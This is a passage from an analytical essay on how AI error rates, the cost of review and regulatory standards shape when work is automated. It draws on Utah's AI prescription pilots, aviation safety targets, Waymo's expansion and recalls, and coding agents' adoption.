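If a failure loses the firm $50,000, a person working alone costs $550 per task, with $50 for the work and $500 for the 1% risk of failure. The reviewed AI costs $11 plus the cost of its errors. Each error costs $5,495 on average, because nine times in ten a person redoes the task for $550 and one time in ten the firm loses $50,000. The reviewed AI is therefore cheaper than the person if its error rate is below $539/$5,495, or 9.8%. If the loss is only $500, the limit is 44%. An assistant can thus be useful at a level of reliability that would be unacceptable without review.

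A firm that already has a reviewer can stop paying for one when the AI errs so rarely that a $10 review costs more than it saves on average. If each error costs the firm $500, that happens when the AI errs on fewer than 2.5% of tasks. If each error costs $50,000, the threshold is about 0.02%, or one error in roughly 4,450 tasks.

| Comparison | Limit with a $500 loss | Limit with a $50,000 loss |
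|---|---|---|
| Reviewed AI is cheaper than a person | 44% | 9.8% |
| Unreviewed AI is cheaper than a person | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| Unreviewed AI is cheaper than reviewed AI | 2.5% | 0.02% |

The last row matters most for automation. An AI that matches the person's 1% error rate could replace an unchecked person in the $50,000 task, but the firm would do better to keep the reviewer until errors were about 45 times rarer. The firm would also do well to have someone check its human employees, so the human error rate to beat may be lower than 1%. The two losses differ by a factor of a hundred, and the error rates at which review ends differ by roughly the same factor. Under the simpler comparison with an unchecked person, the required error rates differ only by a factor of ten. Cheap review therefore spreads out the dates on which firms stop having people check different kinds of work.

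Review also makes the change more gradual. In the $50,000 task, the AI's error rate has to halve nearly nine times between the point where using the AI with a reviewer first pays off and the point where the reviewer is no longer needed. In the $500 task, it has to halve about four times.

Some work is nearly as expensive to check as to do. If review costs $45 instead of $10, reviewed AI is never the cheapest option for the $500 task, so the firm would keep the person until the AI's error rate fell to 10.8% and then switch directly to unreviewed AI. A sudden hand-over is most likely in work like this, where mistakes cost fairly little and checking is slow.

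These figures assume that reviewers stay just as alert when errors become rare, which may be too optimistic. They also assume that the reviewer is a person. If a program can check the work, the firm can keep the review and still automate the job.

### What standards does real work have?

Few employers know how often their staff make mistakes, and tests give only a rough idea. People failed more than a quarter of the desktop tasks in the original OSWorld, but they may fail less often in their own offices, where the setting is familiar and they can ask a colleague or look at the work again the next morning. If so, an AI would have to be more reliable to match them at work than to match their test score.

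Prescription renewals in Utah provide better evidence. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax licensing rules so that companies can try out AI services. One of these companies, Doctronic, has an AI that renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when a doctor still reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals, so the second doctor agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases.

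Doctors evidently disagree with one another about renewals, so a firm can't expect an AI to satisfy all of them. Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* report that clinicians agree with the AI "as often as they agree with each other". This is the human-error bar from the formula, with error measured by disagreement. That measure is imperfect because two doctors can agree on the same mistake. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

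The measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Doctronic's proposal, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a company study of 500 urgent-care cases. The AI's first-choice diagnosis differed from the clinician's in 19% of the cases, but its treatment plan differed in only 0.8%. Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them. An employer who cared about diagnosis would think this system far from ready, while one who cared about treatment might think it ready now.

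Even within one task, some errors matter much more than others. Doctronic's AI referred 28% of prescription renewals to a doctor instead of approving them, and the doctors considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. An unnecessary referral wastes perhaps $39, the price of a video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors, while a wrong renewal can injure someone. If a wrong renewal caused $10,000 of harm on average, saving $39 per renewal would justify a rate of wrong renewals only 0.39 percentage points above the doctors' rate.

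Referrals also let a company meet a strict reliability standard with an AI that would fall short of it alone. Suppose an AI would be wrong on five cases in 100, but it passes 28 of the 100 to a doctor, including four of the five it would get wrong. It then makes one error in the remaining 72 cases, or 1.4%. This works only if the AI can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong, and the Princeton researchers found that newer agents had not consistently become better at that.

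The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set explicit thresholds for another company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, such as antidepressants for patients already taking them. Doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the pharmacy receives the prescription, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% would not have met either threshold. Legion's AI handles a much narrower range of drugs, so agreement may be easier to reach, but the state may also be requiring more agreement than doctors could achieve with each other.

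### How strict can a standard get?

Aviation has the best-known numerical targets. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, for makers of large aircraft, ties the acceptable frequency of a failure to its worst effects. A failure that causes slight discomfort or a little extra work for the crew may occur up to about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 hours for a failure that significantly reduces safety margins, and about once in ten million hours for one that could kill a small number of people. A failure that would normally destroy the aircraft must be rarer than about once in a billion hours. The tolerated failure rate therefore varies a millionfold within a single aircraft.

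The billion-hour target was based on the record of existing aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every ten million hours. Aviation's safety objective was fewer than one accident in the same number of hours. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed only a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion hours.

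Under the cost formula, a newcomer to high-stakes work only has to match the existing record, but aviation regulators asked for a fourfold improvement on it. If regulators treat AI the same way, they will start from the human error rate and set a stricter standard.

A reliability target for a whole system doesn't apply to each part alone. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so engineers add backups that would all have to fail at the same time to cause one. An AI could be much less reliable than the system around it if its backups don't make the same errors it does, but AI models on a panel often make the same errors.

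According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the strictest level of the international standard for safety systems in industrial plants requires less than one dangerous failure in 100,000.

| Work | Human record or required standard |
|---|---|
| Everyday desktop tasks | People failed about 28% of the original OSWorld tasks |
| Renewing common prescriptions | One doctor questioned 9% of the AI's approvals, and two doctors questioned about 3% |
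| Renewing psychiatric prescriptions | Doctors may disagree with fewer than 2% of the first 250 decisions and fewer than 1% of the next 1,000 |
| Industrial safety systems, strictest level | Less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 |
| Aircraft systems, minor failures | Up to about one in 1,000 flight hours |
| Aircraft systems, catastrophic failures | At most about one in a billion flight hours |

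The failure rates tolerated for desk work in the table range from one in four to one in 100, and those for safety equipment are far lower. This comparison is only rough, because the rates use different units, such as tasks and flight hours, and the last three rows describe equipment, not the work of pilots or plant operators.

### Acne treatment without a doctor's visit

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI writes first prescriptions as well as renewals. The service costs $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Patients upload photographs of their faces and answer questions about their health, and Nolla's AI chooses only from a set of treatments approved in advance, all of them applied to the skin. It doesn't handle severe acne or patients under 18.

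ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which a doctor's role shrinks in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor reviews a sample every week.

Nolla chose a task with a small loss per failure. An unsuitable cream may irritate the skin or do nothing, and patients check in every week, so someone can change the treatment before it does much harm. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says that patients who don't improve are passed to a clinician. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. By the formula, a 4% error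 rate could be acceptable for acne cream. The same rate would be alarming in a system that decided which moles might be melanoma, although dermatologists do both kinds of work.

In the second stage, between assistance and full automation, the AI does the work and a person reviews it afterwards. A doctor who reviews a prescription a day late can't prevent an error, but can stop the treatment after a day instead of several weeks. Late review reduces the loss from each error, so a higher error rate is tolerable. It suits any work where people can undo mistakes, such as most bookkeeping entries, but helps little after a bank transfer to a fraudster.

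The first stage saves the doctors little, because they still look at every case. Doctronic's pilot, which has a similar design, was still in its first stage after seven months. Doctors were to check 250 patients' renewals in advance and another 1,000 afterwards, then 5–10% of renewals each month. (Fierce Healthcare later described a second stage in which only 10% of cases are checked.) After about three months, no one had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as moderate at worst. Even so, in April the state's medical licensing board, which had learned about the pilot only after its launch, called for its immediate suspension. The trials are also too small to reveal much about rare harms.

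### How many years apart would occupations open?

If AI error rates fell at the same speed in every field, the delay between handing over work in one field and in another would depend only on how much their tolerated error rates differed. A field that tolerates a thousandth as many errors as another would need about ten more halvings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

If the hazard is constant, the error rate on a task of fixed length halves each time AI's time horizon doubles. Ten halvings, a roughly thousandfold reduction in errors, would then take 3.3 years if the horizon doubles every four months, or 5.8 years if it doubles every seven. But if failures follow the Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6, which Hamilton found typical of AI models, each doubling removes only about a third of the errors, and the same reduction would take about 16.6 doublings.

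| Difference in tolerated error | Constant hazard, 4-month doubling | Constant hazard, 7-month doubling | *k* of 0.6, 4-month doubling | *k* of 0.6, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.1 years | 1.9 years | 1.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 100 times | 2.2 years | 3.9 years | 3.7 years | 6.5 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.3 years | 5.8 years | 5.5 years | 9.7 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 6.6 years | 11.6 years | 11.1 years | 19.4 years |

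This is an illustration and not a forecast. It depends on several assumptions:

- AI starts with the same error rate in every field, on tasks of similar length.
- Errors fall at the same speed everywhere, and they keep falling at that speed even when they are already very rare.
- The tolerated error rate in each field stays the same.
- Employers hand over the work as soon as the AI is reliable enough.

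The first assumption is clearly wrong, and correcting it could change the gaps a great deal. In METR's 2025 comparison, AI's horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Suppose one field allows a hundredth as many errors as another, and AI's horizon in the stricter field is also 50 times shorter. With a constant hazard and a four-month doubling time, the gap grows from 2.2 years to 4.1. If AI's horizon is 50 times longer in the stricter field, the gap shrinks to about four months. The common-threshold view would therefore be more plausible if AI were most reliable where mistakes do the most harm. I know of no reason to expect that in general, though software may be a partial example because good tests make errors easier to catch.

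The second assumption is doubtful at very low error rates. Some errors come from vague instructions or missing facts, and a better model may not remove them. These errors might never matter in a field that tolerates one failure in ten, but they could delay automation for years in a field that tolerates only one in 100,000, until someone fixed them. Tolerated error rates can also change. A regulator may tighten a standard after an accident, or people may accept more errors once there is a new way to undo them.

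The premise that occupations need about the same reliability is false for work as a whole, but it could be roughly true of a large group of office tasks. In the worked examples where the alternative was an unchecked person, the tolerated error rate differed by about a factor of ten between tasks where an error loses $500 and tasks where it loses $50,000. Tasks in that range would become open to automation within one to three years of each other, which many people would experience as a single wave. If firms can buy cheap review, they would stop using human reviewers for these tasks over roughly two to seven years, ending with the tasks where errors cost the most.

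## What did self-driving cars show about reaching high reliability?

Driving is probably the job in which AI has the longest public record of working without a person at the controls. If the common-threshold view were right about driving, developers would have struggled for years, then opened services almost everywhere soon after their cars became reliable enough. If the task-by-task view were right, every new city and kind of road would have needed long work of its own. The history partly fits both views.

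### From a perfect drive to a paid service

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he traced the first demonstrations back to 1986, when a Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo. Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in one of its cars in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close.

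The public had to wait about six more years. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles a year later and Austin, on a limited scale, in 2024. Other forecasts missed by more. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

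Growth was slow even after the first launch. Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles with nobody at the wheel more than two years after opening in Phoenix. By the end of June 2026, its total in five metropolitan areas had passed 270 million. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September 2026. Karpathy's 2025 remark that driverless deployments were "pretty minimal" is therefore out of date, but his doubts about their economics may not be, because Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger.

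### The march of nines

Karpathy's view that every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work comes from his years at Tesla. He calls the process of turning a demonstration into a product a "march of nines", and a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. In about five years, his team got through "maybe three nines or two nines".

At that pace, errors fell tenfold every 20 to 30 months, or halved every six to nine months. AI agents have improved about as fast. On METR's long-run trend, their error rate on a given task halves about every seven months, if the chance of failure per minute of work is constant throughout the task. Karpathy's rule is therefore consistent with fast progress, but the wait depends on how many nines a job needs. At two years per nine, a system that succeeds 90% of the time would reach 99% in two years and 99.9999% in ten.

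The evidence for the rule is thin. Karpathy was recalling his time at one company, wasn't sure how many nines his team had gained, and didn't say what he was counting. METR's estimate that the horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system doubled about every 20 months implies an eightfold improvement in five years, which is less than one nine. Karpathy was also describing the amount of work required, which a company with more engineers, more data or better AI tools could finish sooner.

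Even if the rule holds, it's compatible with both views. Suppose engineers repair the causes of failure one at a time, starting with the most common. If each cause is half as common as the one before, every repair halves the remaining failures, and each nine takes between three and four repairs. But rare causes probably account for a larger share of failures on real roads. If engineers had to repair ten times as many causes for each further nine, the work would also rise tenfold, unless single repairs removed many causes at once. With that many rare causes, a constant amount of work per nine would be a sign of general improvement. Karpathy's account sounds more like local repair, because he says a product meets "all these different pockets of behavior that need patching".

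He also says the rule doesn't apply equally to all jobs. The gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure has serious consequences, which he says is not the case in many jobs. He thinks it is the case in production software, where one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

### Why proof takes so long

A developer also has to show that a system has reached the required reliability. A system that fails with probability *r* in each trial has a (1 − *r*)ⁿ chance of completing *n* trials without a failure. If that chance is 5% and a system completes all *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below *r*. Solving (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *r*), which is about 3/*r* when *r* is small.

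| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 tasks | About 30 tasks |
| 1 in 100 tasks | About 300 tasks |
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | About 3,000 tasks |
| 4.06 crashes per million miles | About 740,000 miles |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | About 275 million miles |

The table uses the crash rate IIHS found for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reports it. This rate covers the kind of crashes people report to the police. By the same formula, a ten-mile demonstration without a failure shows only that a car fails less often than about once every three or four miles.

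*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND research institute, applied this reasoning to deaths. Their result, as given in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, is the last line of the table. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles, and one death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require a record of about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

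The number of years depends on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, the software researcher Derek Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Waymo's growth has also shortened the time needed. Its safety data covered 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 and 270 million three months later. At that pace, 275 million miles would take less than a year and a half.

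But Waymo drove those miles after it had opened to the public. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release, so developers would need other methods too. For example, Waymo's first million miles included two collisions that a driver would have had to report to the police. An average human driver would have about four over that distance, but two is too few to rule out that Waymo's true rate was just as high. IIHS's later sample of 50 million miles contained 64 such crashes, compared with about 203 expected at the human rate, and chance can't explain a difference that large.

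The formula also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, a weakness that the dependability researcher Lorenzo Strigini raised in the same exchange, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo has changed its software, vehicles and cities while collecting the miles. Its old record is evidence about the new version only to the extent that the new version is at least as good as the old one. Office agents have the same problem, since firms often replace the underlying model within months.

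### Did reliability carry over to new cities?

Patel suggested to Karpathy that office agents might avoid the long delay, because much of the time in self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, and current AI models already have a good deal of both. Taking an agent into a new field might be like taking today's self-driving car to a new city, which Patel called "hard but not like a 10-year-long task". Karpathy doubted that models generalise so well "out of the box". The comparison is still useful, because Waymo has taken its cars to many cities.

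Waymo took four years to expand from its first city to its fourth. By November 2026, about two years later, it was in 15 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On 8 July, Waymo announced that its cars would soon drive without a specialist behind the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, at first only for employees. Eight weeks later, it began admitting the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By 14 October, anyone in San Diego or Tampa could order a ride (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Dallas and Houston took longer, opening to everyone in August, six months after the first invited riders in February.

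These dates exclude earlier testing with a specialist on board, so the full process in a new city takes longer. Waymo also prepares several cities at once. Even so, the last stages now take months, and expansion within a city can be faster. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

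A self-driving service may not be equally safe everywhere it operates. IIHS compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same places from 2021 to 2024. At the time, companies had to report even minor incidents, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers had to make the two records comparable. They removed duplicates and reports where the automation was off or no real crash had happened. Of the remaining crashes, they kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Overall, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but the results varied by city.

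| City | Public service began | Waymo's crashes per mile compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2024 (limited) | 4% more (small sample) |

Waymo's crash figures look much worse in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, where service began a year later. That is the opposite of what we would expect if Waymo had to learn each city slowly. San Francisco's streets may be harder to drive, but Streetsblog USA (2026) warns that the gap may come from inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. The Austin figure is based on too few crashes to show much.

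Waymo's own data cover a longer period. Over 270 million miles, the company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, regardless of fault. It had roughly 185 injury crashes, while about 1,025 would have been expected with human drivers. According to Waymo's summary, an earlier peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

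Waymo also reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes in *From the road* (2026), its update at 220 million miles, and in an earlier update. Reliability seems to have held up as the service grew, although cumulative figures would be slow to show a recent change. The lack of further improvement doesn't refute the march of nines, because better software has a limited ability to prevent crashes caused mainly by other drivers. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, found that driverless cars were rarely the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash.

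Waymo's figures cover Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, but not yet its ten newest areas. The figures compare its cars with human driving on surface streets, which exclude freeways, according to Waymo's description of its method.

Freeway driving needed separate work. In Dallas, Waymo planned to begin driverless freeway tests only after it had opened its service on city streets to everyone. By November 2026, it had offered freeway rides in five of its 15 service areas, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. New hardware also needs its own checks. When Waymo put its software into a new Hyundai model in 2026, it put a specialist back in the driver's seat.

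How well Waymo's cars handle snow and left-hand traffic is still largely unknown. Denver has snowy winters, but Waymo opened its service to the public there only in September. Waymo also plans to operate in London and Singapore, where people drive on the left. If its cars adapt to those cities within months, that would be stronger evidence of general skill than adapting to another city in Texas.

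### New kinds of failure

Waymo's average record stayed good, but the company kept finding situations that its cars handled badly. Several led to recalls, in which a company reports a safety defect to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, and corrects it. Waymo usually makes the correction by changing the software in cars it owns.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had evidently detected that they should stop. Waymo linked the error to features meant to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. Behaviour that was sensible around a city bus was dangerous around children, and Waymo issued a remedy specific to it.

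On faster roads, a Waymo car that detected a flooded lane might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo first tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps, as *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026) records. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall. The interim measure made the service safer by limiting the conditions the cars had to handle, which is a common way to gain reliability before the ability itself improves.

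Freeway construction zones have been the hardest to fix. Waymo found at least 13 cases of its cars entering closed sections, six in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven in San Francisco in May, according to American Bazaar (2026). The seven in May happened on one day, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes Waymo's explanation that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

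*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped driving on freeways, began updating the software on 16 June and returned on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another active closure, near Burlingame, California. The next day, one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

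*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that two more recalls followed that month, covering all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* says Waymo was still working on a remedy for the first but had reportedly already deployed one for the second.

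Failures this rare are hard to find in advance. Waymo drove more than 30 million miles in April and May, so 13 cases are about one every two or three million miles, though the rate per freeway mile must have been higher. A test of a million miles on the same mix of roads would probably have missed the fault. It appeared in several cars at once because they all ran the same software, whereas seven human drivers would be unlikely to misread the same cones on the same day.

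The recalls support the task-by-task view in one respect, because each came from a particular situation and needed its own repair. But the situations weren't limited to one city. Because the cars shared one system, those in Phoenix and San Francisco made the same kind of mistake in construction zones, and Waymo could send the correction to the whole fleet.

California's decision also shows that a good average safety record may not be enough to satisfy a regulator. Waymo could cite 82% fewer injury crashes, and nobody had been hurt in the construction zone near Burlingame. The regulator still wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on the freeways.

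### Remote helpers and Tesla's approach

A driverless car can still depend on people. Karpathy argued that companies had not fully removed the driver but had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", in centres where staff help the cars remotely, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. IIHS places Waymo's cars at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means they do all the driving themselves under certain conditions, but a remote worker may help when it is unclear what the car should do.

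A power cut in San Francisco showed the limits of relying on remote workers for help. According to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, Waymo had to take its cars off the road because they couldn't cope without working traffic lights. Waymo said in December 2025 that its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. It said the power cut produced so many requests at once that some answers came late and stopped cars added to the congestion. Waymo planned to give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

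Staffing for the average number of help requests works well if cars get into difficulty independently, but it fails when one event causes trouble for hundreds at once. An insurer whose AI agents send the claims they are unsure about to a small human team could have the same problem after a storm, when claims are more numerous and more unusual.

Tesla sells cars that rely mainly on cameras and has its customers supervise the software, while Waymo owns its fleet and fits each car with many more sensors. Karpathy, who used to lead self-driving at Tesla and so is hardly neutral, thinks the extra sensors gave Waymo an early start but that Tesla's strategy will scale better. Tesla's approach collects experience on far more roads from the beginning, but it relies on the driver for the last nines of reliability, so the software assists drivers rather than replacing them.

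IIHS says that watching a system do most of the driving is monotonous and wears down people's attention, and that many drivers trust such systems too much. The same could happen to an office worker who has approved 500 correct invoices in a row.

No comparable crash rate exists for Tesla's robotaxis. Companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Without mileage, crash counts can't show whether a service is safe. The public record therefore supports conclusions about Waymo, but provides little evidence on whether a cheaper and more general approach can reach the same reliability.

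### How far does the comparison with office work go?

A single Waymo driving system now works in 15 metropolitan areas, and the later ones took much less time than the first, which supports the view that its skill is general. Waymo did not have to repeat in Tampa what it did between 2014 and 2020. Once the system was reliable enough in one place, it was nearly reliable enough in many others. This resembles what the common-threshold view predicts, except that expansion was gradual and came only after several years in a few cities.

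Waymo's experience gives some support to the view that self-driving cars become reliable through fixes to specific faults. After millions of miles, its cars still had faults in handling school buses, floods, construction cones and police officers. The construction-zone fault came back after Waymo had corrected it. More general improvements might have prevented some of these failures, but Waymo learned about them by driving.

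Both cases are about a single occupation. A taxi driver in Phoenix and one in Tampa do the same job, so Waymo's expansion to new cities is comparable to an accounting agent moving from one firm to another. The expansion suggests that differences between workplaces may take months to overcome, while differences between occupations could take longer. Waymo has had much more trouble moving from streets to freeways, which may be a better guide to what happens when the work itself changes.

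Several differences should make office work faster to automate than driving. A driving error can kill, so driving requires far higher reliability than most desk work. Driverless taxis also need permits, which a regulator can restrict within days. Many office tasks need no licence, though medicine and law are closer to driving in this respect. Every additional taxi requires a car, while a firm can run another copy of an agent on rented computers. Karpathy accepted this point and said that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical.

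An agent that reconciles accounts also has more time than a car, which has to react within a fraction of a second. Patel suggested that this limits the car to a fairly small model. The agent can use a large model, attempt a step several times and run a checker before it commits to anything. If it is still unsure, it can leave the entry for someone to review later. A person can also reverse many of its mistakes, though not the release of a confidential file to the wrong client.

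Reliability is also easier to prove for an invoice-processing agent than for a self-driving car. A firm can test the agent on last year's invoices, for which it already knows the right answers, without any risk to customers. Three hundred invoices without an error would show a failure rate below 1%, and a new version of the agent could repeat the test the same day. In the strictest case of the earlier cost example, a firm would drop its reviewer only when the agent made about one error in 4,450 tasks. Showing that would take some 13,000 tasks without an error, compared with 275 million miles of driving for a car. The firm would still have to assume that next year's invoices will resemble last year's.

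In other ways, high reliability is easier to reach in driving. Driving is one task with fairly stable rules, and Karpathy thinks general software engineering is in some ways much harder because it is so much broader. Many driving failures also come to light at once, through a collision, a blocked road or a video that another motorist posts online. A wrong entry in a ledger may go unnoticed, and so uncorrected, until an audit.

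## What has kept companies from leaving work to agents?

Office agents need no vehicles and few permits, so if unreliability were the only obstacle, companies should hand work to them soon after the models become reliable enough. Programming is the closest thing to a test of this. Coding agents improved greatly in late 2025, and public records show how quickly programmers adopted them.

### The change in programming

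In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left the rest to agents. By December, agents were writing about 80% of it. He thought they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He later described an agent that built a video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes from a plain-English request, and said the same job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier (The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*).

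Other programmers noticed the same change, which *November Inflection* (2026) dates to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. It quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought the models had improved only slightly but had crossed "an invisible capability line" that opened up many harder problems. This is the mechanism of the common-threshold view, within one field. Boris Cherny reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had written every line of his last 30 days' work, which came to 259 pull requests, or proposals to merge a set of changes into a project (Willison (2025)). Cherny created Claude Code, so he has an interest in its success.

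Karpathy's change of mind was smaller than it looked. In October 2025 he had said that agents "just don't work", but Willison points out that Karpathy meant agents that could stand in for an employee or an intern. He already found coding agents good at routine code, though unhelpful on an unusual project of his own. Some of the suddenness may also come from the Christmas break, which gave busy programmers time to try the new models. Karpathy still advised people to watch the agents closely on code that matters, since they made wrong assumptions and kept building on them.

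Usage rose steeply, but over a year rather than a month. In the week of 29 September 2025, Claude Code made about 0.7% of the public commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. By mid-March 2026 it made 4.5%, according to Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026). At the end of November, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found Claude Code's mark on 16.9% of 1,990 recent pull requests. Commits and pull requests are different units, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Many agents also leave no mark, so the true share is higher.

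Programmers who maintain widely used software have been slower to change, or at least to say so. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found that the share of commits declaring AI help rose from 0.08% in August 2025 to 4.92% in July 2026. The share naming an agent as author was about 0.4% in both months. These figures fit what the blogger addyo suspected in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, that the change applied more to new or personal projects than to existing ones.

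Much of the extra code developers write with AI has not reached users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Adopting autocomplete, then interactive agents, then autonomous agents raised commits by a combined 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%. Across four app marketplaces, people published more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow.

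Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the people who still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate that AI output and human effort substitute poorly for each other, with an elasticity of 0.25. If the two carry equal weight at some stage of the work, which is a simplification, their kind of model gives:

output = ∛(2 / (1/*c*³ + 1/*r*³))

Here *c* is the amount of code and *r* the amount of human review, each relative to where it started. If review stays the same, tripling the code raises output by 24%, and unlimited code raises it by 26%. Part of the measured gap may have other causes, such as agents splitting the same work into more commits, or people writing programs they never meant to publish. But the result still counts against the expectation that a reliable agent will transform a field by itself, because it comes from the field where agents work best.

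### Why code may be a special case

Karpathy attributes the progress in code to the fact that an AI can practise it. It can start again after a failed attempt, easily make many attempts and get an automatic score for each one. In April 2026 he added that businesses pay well for code, so AI companies put more of their people to work on it. He contrasted OpenAI's coding agent, which could restructure a whole program in an hour, with its voice assistant, which fumbled simple questions. The contrast isn't quite fair because, as Willison notes, the voice assistant ran on a much older model.

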